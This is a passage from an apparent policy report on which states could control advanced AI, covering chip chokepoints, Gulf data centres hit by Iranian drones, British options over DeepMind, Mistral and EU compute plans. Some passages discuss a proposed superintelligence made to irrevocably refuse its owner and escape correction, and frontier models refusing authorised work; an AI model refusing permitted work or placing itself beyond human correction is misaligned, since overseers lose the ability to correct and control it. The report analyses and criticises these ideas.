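A chip breakthrough would address the shortage directly. Huawei's main hope is LogicFolding, a technique for stacking layers of processor circuits so that older manufacturing methods can fit more transistors into a given area. China is strong in chip packaging, and export controls do not cover many of the tools for bonding layers together. Huawei has begun with phone chips because they are small and run cool, but scaling up to large AI chips will be hard. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that makes 70% of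 small phone dies without defects would do so for only 12% of large AI dies. Since a stack needs two good dies, about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1% of the AI stacks, unless manufacturers improved the process.

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked processors in 2028. Even under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028. If advanced AI arrives before 2030, Huawei will almost certainly be too late to supply the winning project, but if it takes until the late 2030s, today's shortage may matter very little.

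An American slowdown could help China much sooner. If American labs alone stopped development for six months, they would lose roughly all of their current lead in released models, though they would restart with far more chips. Trump has ruled out slowing down deliberately, but power shortages, lawsuits, the loss of foreign researchers or a crisis over Taiwan could still slow the labs. If such a slowdown left each country's labs with a 40% chance of winning, and Beijing had a 90% chance of commanding its labs, Beijing would have a 36% chance of controlling advanced AI. Washington would need the same 90% chance of commanding its own labs to match that.

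## Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make things that every frontier AI project needs. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and room for data centres. None of the six has a lab close to the frontier, so they could control advanced AI only by using these resources to direct somebody else's project. They might be able to delay a project or bargain over its terms, but there is little sign that they could direct one.

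### The path of an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia usually design AI chips. Factories then use light to print the designs onto discs of silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost about $250 million each. If ASML stopped deliveries, factories could keep using the machines they already had, and the shortage would appear a year or more later, when new factories had no machines to install. If ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts, output would probably fall within months. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) suggests that lithography is the one critical constraint keeping China from making AI chips entirely by itself.

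Japan makes most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which chip patterns are printed, and a large share of its silicon wafers. Factories use these up constantly, and some photoresists spoil within months, so a cut-off could disrupt production quite soon. Japan did something similar in July 2019, when it began to require a licence for each shipment of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean chip production never stopped. Companies found other sources, and Korean suppliers learned to make more hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, so some of Japan's best customers relied on it less by the time it lifted the restrictions in 2023.

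SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, and the American company Micron could not replace them quickly. If South Korea stopped exporting this memory, Nvidia would probably run short within a few months. South Korea could also help China a great deal by supplying it, because memory limits Huawei's production of AI chips more than anything else.

In Taiwan, TSMC makes the processor and usually joins it to the memory, a step called packaging. Even chips from American factories have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes a confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry. The study found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to last several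 months. A new leading-edge factory takes three to five years to build, according to HSToday's *Semiconductors*, so if supply from Taiwan stopped, the shortage could last for years after those stocks ran out.

AI labs would keep the chips they already had. But the world's computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a lab that went a year without new chips would then have about 30% of the computing power it might have expected.

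The table compares the four chokepoints. The times are rough estimates that assume ordinary stocks.

| If this supply stopped | Time before it hurt | American reply | Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch EUV machines | A year or more, or months if servicing stopped too | Withhold American parts that ASML needs | China gets none already, and is trying to build its own |
| Japanese materials | A few months | Use stocks, pay new suppliers, press Japan as its military protector | Withhold rare earths from Japanese industry |
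| Korean memory | A few months | Buy more from Micron, threaten tariffs | Disrupt Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China |
| Taiwanese fabrication and packaging | Three to six months | Ration chips, expand factories in Arizona, threaten tariffs or arms sales | Blockade the island, rely on its own less advanced factories |

Chip factories need helium, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply. War closed the Strait of Hormuz on 28 February 2026 and damaged production sites around the Gulf. RealClearWire's *America's AI Advantage Runs Into Trouble in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) warned that the loss of helium threatened American AI plans. But Epoch AI judged in April that even a long crisis probably wouldn't derail the growth in computing power.

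Small inputs like these are also cheap to stockpile if they can be stored for long. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes a specialty gas and chemical industry worth roughly $5 billion, on which the whole $1 trillion chip industry depends. That is less than 1% of what America's biggest technology companies expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026. A government that feared a cut-off could therefore store extra months of supply fairly easily. Nobody can stockpile next year's AI chips, because TSMC has not made them yet.

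### What Washington and Beijing can do in reply

The United States has some leverage over nearly every supplier. ASML's EUV machines use light sources from its San Diego factory, so Washington could stop the company from making more of the machines. TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC within the American sphere of influence for that reason. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American troops or weapons for their defence.

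Taiwan has the tightest chokepoint and could stop the American AI industry within months, yet it has recently made more concessions to Washington than it has won, to keep its largest protector friendly. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* describes how the Trump administration set a 32% baseline tariff on Taiwanese goods and threatened higher duties to make Taipei push its chipmakers to invest in America. Under an agreement in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. Taiwan's government promised the companies $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

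The Stimson Center thinks Taiwan's investments in the United States could strengthen the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's importance to the chip trade protects it from attack. However, every chip factory that opens in Arizona gives Washington slightly less reason to defend the island. This will happen slowly, since Jacobs reports that American factories will still make only about 10% of the world's chips in 2030, although that figure covers simple chips as well as advanced ones.

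China can also retaliate, as the Dutch government found in autumn 2025 after it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers warned of shortages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. China had responded more mildly to American chip controls in 2023, by requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. CSIS's *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains* points out that licences let Beijing raise or lower exports without banning them. China also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

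Suppliers to China have money at stake too. China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than a third of world sales, according to Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026). But the more often foreigners refuse to sell, the more Chinese factories buy at home. American Affairs argues that without American controls, those factories would have been reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools.

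If China seized TSMC's factories, it would probably get very little from them, because the production lines would soon stop without Dutch spare parts, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese engineers. ASML can also reportedly disable its machines remotely. But this would not help the United States much. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) used a 2023 tabletop exercise with American officials and companies, and found generally no good short-term response to the disruption that would follow a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan.

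### Who a chip shortage would hurt more

China's economy would suffer more than America's from a general shortage of chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, so it includes factories that buy chips only inside other parts, such as a carmaker that buys Chinese circuit boards containing Taiwanese chips. Epoch AI modelled a shock to supplies from Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

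Other estimates also show China losing more than the United States, but by a smaller ratio. According to the industry study that Mickle describes, losing Taiwanese chips would reduce output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States, a ratio of about 1.5. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost China 11% of GDP in the first year and the United States 6.6%, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That ratio is about 1.7, though a war would also disrupt shipping and finance. China is more exposed partly because it assembles so much of the world's electronics. It receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity.

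The suppliers would also be hurt. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost South Korea 23% of GDP and Japan 14.7%, both far more than the United States would lose. An embargo would do less damage than a war, but a government that shut down one of its main export industries might still lose more than its customer did, which makes the threat of an embargo harder to believe.

The 2.7 figure is a poor guide to the AI race, because a country's economy and its AI labs depend on different chips. Nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips depend on TSMC, while Huawei's processors now come mainly from factories in China. If a crisis stopped TSMC and spared Huawei, American labs would lose almost all their new chips, but Chinese labs would lose much less.

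China would still catch up slowly. The United States had about 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if its share of the world's stock matched its share of deliveries since 2022. ChinaTalk estimated that China had 2.8 million. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 in 2026, and at that rate it would need more than ten years to make up the difference. But a government that expected to fall further behind might prefer a race in which nobody got many new chips, even if its wider economy suffered more.

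### Forethought's plan for middle powers

Forethought has a plan for turning this kind of leverage into lasting protection. The plan depends on the United States needing its allies to beat China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes a similar argument, that only a coalition can match China's scale. In the plan's first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI is improving quickly. In the second, they would use that strength to ensure that any superintelligence will refuse to help its owner crush them. Forethought thinks success at either stage could be enough to protect them.

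The first stage aims mainly for frontier access, meaning permission and practical ability to use the best models. Middle powers would keep supplying chips and equipment. In return, their companies would get models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. Middle powers would also host secure data centres, buy shares in AI companies and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. Forethought does not recommend that they try to build frontier models, because catching up with the United States would be very hard.

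Access could be worth a lot if AI companies keep only a small part of the value their models create. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy, AI companies keep a fifth, and 60% of the rest goes to factory owners, workers and other firms outside the United States. Other countries would then gain $4.8 trillion a year, more than twice what the AI companies kept. Forethought gives this as the hopeful case. It depends on factories, skilled people and trusted brands staying scarce. A superintelligence that could quickly design and run new factories in America would make foreign ones less valuable.

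One weakness of trading chips for access is that the leader could cut off access much faster than an ally could hurt it by withholding chips. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the Commerce Department's order, while a chip embargo would take months to have an effect. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, if allies stopped supplying the leader in month 18 and the shortage took five months to arrive, the leader's capability would double twice more before then. An ally would therefore have to stop supplying chips on early signs of bad faith, when it was least sure that it had been cheated.

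Frontier access also usually means access to products on sale. An American lab could honour every contract while keeping a much stronger model for its own research. A better agreement would also cover unreleased systems, but the allies would need inspectors to find out whether such systems existed.

### The threat to side with China

Forethought suggests that middle powers guard against American bad faith by having a credible alternative. If Washington refused them access and Beijing offered it, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable.

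The threat to side with China would be serious if anyone believed it. South Korea could help China fastest, because Huawei could fit Korean memory to processors it already knows how to make. Dutch EUV machines would take years to have much effect, because Chinese engineers would have to install them and learn to run them. *Geopolitics and Global Value Chain in East Asia* (Chan, 2025) names the United States, Japan and the Netherlands as the dominant exporters of chipmaking equipment. Even if Japan and the Netherlands sided with China, it would still have to replace the American tools.

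One important supplier could disrupt American production alone, but several would have to cooperate to build up China's. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of going through with the plan, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did and a less than 1% chance that all four did. The plan is therefore better suited to hurting the United States than to providing the alternative that is supposed to make the threat credible.

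These countries also have strong reasons to avoid depending on China. Taiwan cannot easily side with a government that claims its territory. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, according to The Straits Times. The Netherlands would risk its place in NATO by siding with China. The US government knows this and would probably expect them to back down.

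Middle powers can already download strong Chinese open-weight models without changing sides, so an American cut-off would be less damaging. But the best of those models are some months behind the frontier, and Beijing could stop publishing new ones.

Forethought suggests a stronger guarantee for when governments start taking superintelligence seriously. Allies would demand kill switches that let them destroy the machines in American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This would fix the difference in speed. However, hackers or an enemy could attack the switch, and the United States might have copied its best model to a site without one. A president also seems very unlikely to give a foreign government the power to disable the country's most important military technology. A country with enough leverage to get a kill switch might already have enough to stop Washington from withdrawing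 access.

### Why the last step may fail

In the second stage, the United States would bind itself by building a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In Forethought's optimistic case, America would give up little by doing this. It could still protect itself and become as rich as it liked, and its allies would have less reason to obstruct it. The allies would be much poorer than America, but their citizens could be very rich by today's standards.

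Forethought also explains that this might not work, because a promise that the United States could reverse would not protect anyone. Officials could retrain the system, switch it off, build a stronger one without the restriction, or send soldiers to destroy its data centres. To make the promise binding, the country would have to give AI political and military power that no future government could take back. Many Americans would think this was insane, and they would have a good case. It would also leave nobody able to correct any other serious fault in the system.

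Verification would be extremely difficult. Inspectors could perhaps confirm how a lab had trained a model, but they would also need to know whether people and other AI systems could together overpower the model, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Forethought thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, with no clear point at which humans could no longer take back control. Allies would then never know exactly when, or whether, they had become safe.

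The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that Washington would resist. The department objected to a supplier whose models might refuse authorised work, and Forethought's second stage would require the government to accept a far broader refusal and make it permanent.

Timing also makes the bargain harder, because middle powers have the most leverage before the United States pulls far ahead, but their governments may not take superintelligence seriously until it has. Forethought wants them to start now with smaller demands, such as seeing the written rules for the powerful models the American government uses and requiring military AI to obey international law. These demands seem much more achievable. They would not bind a superintelligence, but they would give allies some practice at checking American systems while the United States still needs their chips.

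Forethought acknowledges that stronger middle powers could make the world more dangerous by intensifying competition or making war more likely, and that alerting them to superintelligence might speed up its arrival. But it argues that several independent democracies would be safer than one dominant state whose political system might fail, and that these democracies could press both superpowers to slow down.

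### What the Gulf states can buy

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can offer cheap energy, quick construction approval and very large state investment funds. Abu Dhabi's technology group G42 is developing a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate the first gigawatt. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, also plans large data centres.

Money alone buys little influence over a frontier lab. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, $10 billion would buy about 1% of the company. A stake that size might help a government negotiate access, but would not let the government choose what the company trains or whom it serves. The Gulf states can afford larger stakes, though Washington would probably object if one of them tried to buy control.

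Nvidia needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to send its advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. If one Blackwell does the work of about two and a half H100s, each company's allowance was less than 90,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of that year. American companies can also own chips there and rent them out, as Amazon and Microsoft do.

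The host government could seize those machines, but Washington would then stop sending new ones. If the UAE seized 3% of the world's computing power and the rest kept growing at the recent rate, its share would fall to about 0.9% after a year and 0.3% after two. Seizure would make sense only if a short period of control were enough, and even then the American owner might delete the model first.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

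Hosting data centres also gives a country more to defend. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. On 1 March its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and a loss of power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

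The attack knocked out two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. An availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and connections, so customers can keep working if another zone fails. This setup protects customers well against a fire or a power cut, but much less against an enemy who can attack several sites on the same day. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 of Amazon's cloud services had problems. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes disruption to banking and payments.

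Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud. The American armed forces run an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's services, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but they did not disclose whether the attack affected them. Iran then threatened other data centres in the region.

The strikes hit ordinary cloud facilities, so they are only indirect evidence of how a large AI training site would fare. Such a site might be easier to disable, because a training run needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, and damage to the site's power or cooling could stop all of them. A company can move a bank's records to another country far more quickly than it can replace a gigawatt of computing power. Gulf governments can buy more air defences, but they will now have to persuade American companies that the companies' largest data centres would be safe within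 range of Iranian drones. A prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, according to Epoch AI.

### Why some rankings put the UAE second

Some published rankings place the UAE above China in AI computing power, but they do not appear to count only machines that are already running. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the UAE 23.1 million H100-equivalents, second to the United States with 39.7 million. The ten countries on its list total about 79 million, more than four times Stanford HAI's figure of about 17.1 million for the whole world at the end of 2025.

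TRG also counts chips, and for some countries its two sets of figures cannot refer to the same machines.

| Country | H100-equivalents | AI chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

A ratio of 2.4 is plausible for recent Nvidia chips, but no chip on the market in 2025 was close to 123 times as powerful as an H100.

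The most likely explanation is that TRG counted planned sites. Its article does not say whether it did, but it relies on Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, which the Federal Reserve has used to chart planned ones. The UAE's 6.4 gigawatts in the ranking would also make sense if that figure included the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. South Korea's entry has the same problem. TRG gives it 5.1 million H100-equivalents, although Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list it among allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

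The chip counts are probably missing for the same reason. Developers often announce how much electricity a future site will have without saying how many chips they will buy. An analyst can estimate computing power from the electricity and leave the number of chips blank. TRG's figures for the UAE imply about 0.28 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.7 in Stanford HAI's worldwide figures, which suggests that TRG's estimate assumes future chips far more efficient than today's.

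The ranking also makes China look much too weak. It puts China seventh, behind India, with 400,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate is seven times as high. The ranking's figure is probably low because China discloses so little.

Epoch AI's import data give a rough upper limit for the UAE's AI computing power. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the world's total. At that share, they had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, split among Britain, Japan, Malaysia, the UAE and all the others. The UAE could rise well above its present position if it completes its campus, but American companies would operate much of it, and Washington would still decide whether to allow further chip exports.

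## Britain, France and the European Union

Which state ranks third in AI, behind the United States and China, depends on the measure. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) calls Britain the world's third-largest AI market. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, also ranks Britain third in installed servers, with 2.7 million, compared with 33.4 million in the United States and 21.2 million in China. But it counts only two notable language models from Britain in 2025 and six from Europe, compared with nine from South Korea, 62 from China and 104 from the United States.

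Europe looks stronger as a single unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. China has about 11% measured by electricity, but only 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe therefore hosts roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies are known to own, though smuggled and rented chips might triple the Chinese figure. China has a larger lead in AI labs, with several within months of the frontier. The only European-owned lab that comes close is Mistral, in Paris.

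### British talent and early access

Tugendhat, a former British security minister, and Ahlberg, a technology entrepreneur, write in *The Two Empires of AI* that a country needs a few exceptional engineers, a great deal of electricity and investors who can wait years for a return if it wants to build frontier AI by itself. They think Britain has the engineers but not enough electricity or patient investors.

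American labs also want those engineers. Shehadi (2026), in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, reports that Anthropic announced London offices for 800 employees and OpenAI said it would double its London staff of 200. This keeps skilled people in Britain, but they work on American models, and British start-ups have to compete with American salaries to hire them.

Britain's most unusual asset is its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, including ones from Google DeepMind, under voluntary agreements described by Fortune (2025). The institute can warn British ministers that a dangerous or decisive system is coming, and few other governments have staff who could. It cannot tell a lab what to build, and its access depends on the goodwill of companies in California and the US government. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered every foreign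 national, which presumably included the institute's testers.

British governments have mostly given up on matching the leaders in AI. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain should make itself an indispensable partner in a few areas, according to a statement from the science and technology department (DSIT), *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that Britain can't out-build the United States or China and shouldn't try. It recommends enough domestic computing power to run critical services, which takes much less computing power than training frontier models.

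The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* warned in 2025 that Britain was unlikely to reach its target of 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030 at the pace it was then building. Documented plans came to only 1.4 gigawatts. In April 2026 Britain launched a Sovereign AI Fund with £500 million to invest in British AI start-ups, but New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026) reports that Americans own more than a third of the companies it has backed. The government attached no conditions, so it cannot stop those companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a larger firm.

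### What Britain could do with DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the failure to keep it British-owned a major strategic loss. According to *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, no regulator examined the deal, because start-ups with little revenue fall below the thresholds for review. The lab still has its headquarters in London. A reader of Forethought's middle-power plan pointed out that it is still a British-registered company and suggested that Britain could take it over.

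Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind would be little help in a crisis. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises the AI Security Institute priority technical access to its frontier models. The agreement lasts three years and is not legally binding. The other party is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. The department that signed for Britain no longer exists, according to TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*.

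Ministers would need legal powers to go further, and they have several.

| Legal route | What ministers could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Block a new transfer of DeepMind's shares or of some valuable assets, including software | Covers only deals since November 2020, so it cannot undo Google's purchase |
| Export Control Act 2002 | Forbid staff to send controlled software or technical data abroad | Does nothing about copies already abroad |
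| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Requisition property in a serious emergency | Emergency rules lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and Parliament must approve them within a week |
| A new Act of Parliament | Direct the company's work, or nationalise it | Applies in practice only to people and property in Britain |

A new Act is the most powerful of these, and Parliament can pass one quickly. On a single Saturday in April 2025, it passed a law that let ministers direct operations at Chinese-owned British Steel. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament the way the US Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Google could claim compensation, but that would come later.

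Model files, unlike a steelworks, can be moved out of the country in an afternoon. Google would learn of the bill as soon as ministers announced it, and could cut off London's access to its systems before Parliament voted. Emergency rules under the 2004 Act would give less warning, but ministers would have to show that there was an emergency, and a court could quash the rules.

If the government took over the London offices without warning, it would get the building, its computers, any intellectual property the British company owns, and whichever employees chose to stay. Many employees could move to California or join another lab. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and most of its data centres are in the United States. It doesn't publish where it keeps the models' weights, but it almost certainly has copies outside Britain.

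Washington could also act against a seizure. If the Commerce Department sent Google an order worded like the one it sent Anthropic, DeepMind's British employees would lose access to the company's best models. The House of Lords Library explains that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. British ministers would find it much harder to obtain files from a server in Oregon. Tugendhat and Ahlberg write that although DeepMind's building is in King's Cross, sovereignty lies in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters.

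If Britain somehow obtained a complete copy of the best model, it could run the model on a small scale. Its largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's class, or 0.03% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That would be enough for some valuable government work but not for training a competitive successor, since OpenAI alone was renting about 300 times as much computing power. Ministers could also requisition private data centres, but they would then have trouble buying new American chips.

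Seizing the lab would therefore do more to slow Google down than to give Britain advanced AI. If losing its London researchers delayed Google by several months, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese labs would benefit most. A threat to disrupt the lab might still win Britain better terms of access, provided the government never had to carry it out.

Britain could also try to buy DeepMind from Google, an idea that the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the AI Security Institute, raised in a 2018 essay. It would be vastly more expensive today. Nobody publishes a valuation for DeepMind alone, but in May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about half of what the British state spends in a year. Google would also have to agree to sell.

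### Mistral and French electricity

France has an ambitious AI lab with a domestic headquarters, Mistral, while Britain sold its equivalent. Mistral raised about $3.4 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of around $24 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). That valuation is about a fortieth of Anthropic's. Mistral's backers include ASML and Samsung.

In October Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 38 and called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that at least five Chinese open models did better. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 at about a ninth of the cost per task, and another Chinese model scored 42 with a third as many parameters as Large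 4.

By a rough estimate from these scores, Mistral was at least seven to nine months behind the American frontier. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 44 and was probably four to six months behind at the time, and Mistral's model scored lower three months later. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the model disproves the idea that Europe cannot compete, and he is right about some narrower tasks. It scored 82% on one cybersecurity test, the highest of any model, but some of the best American models scored almost nothing because they refused to do the work. In August, Mistral had also begun offering customers a model from Beijing's Z.ai, according to CNA's *France's Mistral launches AI model it says outperforms some Chinese rivals*.

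A lag of under a year is impressive for a company with so little hardware. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each does the work of two and a half H100s, that is about 9,500 H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. But following other labs costs much less than leading them, because Mistral can learn from what they publish and release. A lab that wanted to reach advanced AI first would also have to fund the discoveries and the failed experiments.

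The French state has more control over Mistral than Britain has over DeepMind. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral, and ministers can block foreign takeovers of firms in sensitive technologies, including AI. In 2020 they stopped an American company from buying Photonis, which makes parts for night-vision equipment. France's difficulty is that Mistral is unlikely to develop advanced AI first. China has a similar problem with its companies, but France's is far more severe. If Mistral had a 1% chance of developing advanced AI first and keeping hold of it, even complete control over the company would give the French government only a 1% chance of controlling advanced AI.

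Electricity is the main reason to expect France to do better. France gets about two-thirds of its power from nuclear reactors and exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024. That averages about 10 gigawatts, slightly more than all the AI data centres in the United States used that year. The surplus isn't all available around the clock, and neighbouring countries have come to rely on it. Still, a developer who can connect to the French grid quickly avoids one of the worst delays in building a large site. Much of the money for the biggest French projects comes from abroad, including the UAE, so French companies will not own all the computers in France.

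### The EU's market and its computing sites

The EU's plan for public computing power centres on "gigafactories", sites with up to 100,000 advanced AI chips each. *Capability club*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, puts the investment at €20 billion. A site with 100,000 Blackwell chips would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Such a site would transform what Mistral or a European university could train. But the world's stock has been more than tripling each year, so a site that opened in 2028 would have a much smaller share of the total.

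Europe has more power as a customer. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. American labs have good reason to comply while they depend on selling to some 450 million people. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. A lab could avoid most of these rules by keeping its best system for internal research, and one that expected a decisive advantage might accept losing European sales. Europe's regulators therefore have little influence over the system that matters most for the ranking.

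### Europe's share of compute in 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent's share of AI compute will rise from 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031. It projects that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370, with growth slowing from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because manufacturers cannot make enough lithography machines. For Europe, it uses its own database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. The database shows about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031, with France holding 37%.

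The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of the announced projects. If they completed only half, Europe would have less than 3% of the world's compute. The forecast is also likely to miss some future European compute, because it estimates the world total from what chip factories can supply but counts only announced projects in Europe. Few developers in 2026 have announced what they will open in 2031. The fall after 2028 may partly reflect this gap in the data, though the forecasters think the two errors partly cancel out.

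The same group also describes a future in which Europe changes its policy and its share reaches 15%. Chip factories are already working near their limits, so Europe would mostly have to attract chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. About 9 percentage points would come from the United States and 1.5 from China. Europe would need roughly 35 gigawatts more than in the main forecast. At $40 billion a gigawatt, a typical figure for a site with its chips, that would cost about $1.4 trillion by 2031. Frederike objects in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* that the build-out would be very expensive and that the target depends on an assumption about demand.

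American companies would pay for much of it, since the plan relies partly on making Europe more attractive to them. They would therefore own a large part of the extra computing power in Europe. This computing power would not give Europe a frontier lab, but it would give governments more to inspect or switch off, and the forecasters hope that this would make Washington hesitate before cutting Europe off.

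### Who would join a shared project

Several writers think European countries could compete by pooling resources with each other and with partners abroad. ECFR proposes an EU-led club with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share access to their computing sites and fund research on alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robots, hoping to find a cheaper way to reach the frontier. France and Germany announced a similar Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, backed by 30 leading researchers.

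A smaller group might be easier to organise. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests starting with India's engineers, France's low-carbon electricity and Japan's precision hardware. India also has a large market and at least 5 gigawatts of announced data centres. Its model-building company BharatGen has joined Project Tapestry, a consortium launched in May by the AI Alliance (2026), an industry group that IBM and Meta founded. The consortium wants its members to train a frontier model together while each keeps control of its own data. Spreading the training across countries avoids a dispute over where to put the chips, but chips on different continents exchange data far more slowly than chips in one building.

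The most demanding proposal is *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026). Leicht thinks the coalition would need to be large enough to pay for the project and loyal enough to withstand American pressure, and names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be useful, but they depend so heavily on the United States that Leicht doubts they would reliably join. For example, Washington could offer Britain new data centres and an exemption from export controls, and a British government might well accept. To prevent such deals, members would commit most of their money, staff and computing power in advance, in a way they could not easily reverse.

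Even likely members, such as Canada, are uncertain. Canada has the AI company Cohere, a strong research tradition and plans for at least 3.6 gigawatts of data centres. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Five months later he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. A policy adviser at a meeting BetaKit attended said Canada did not have the right chips to make demands by itself.

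### What it would cost

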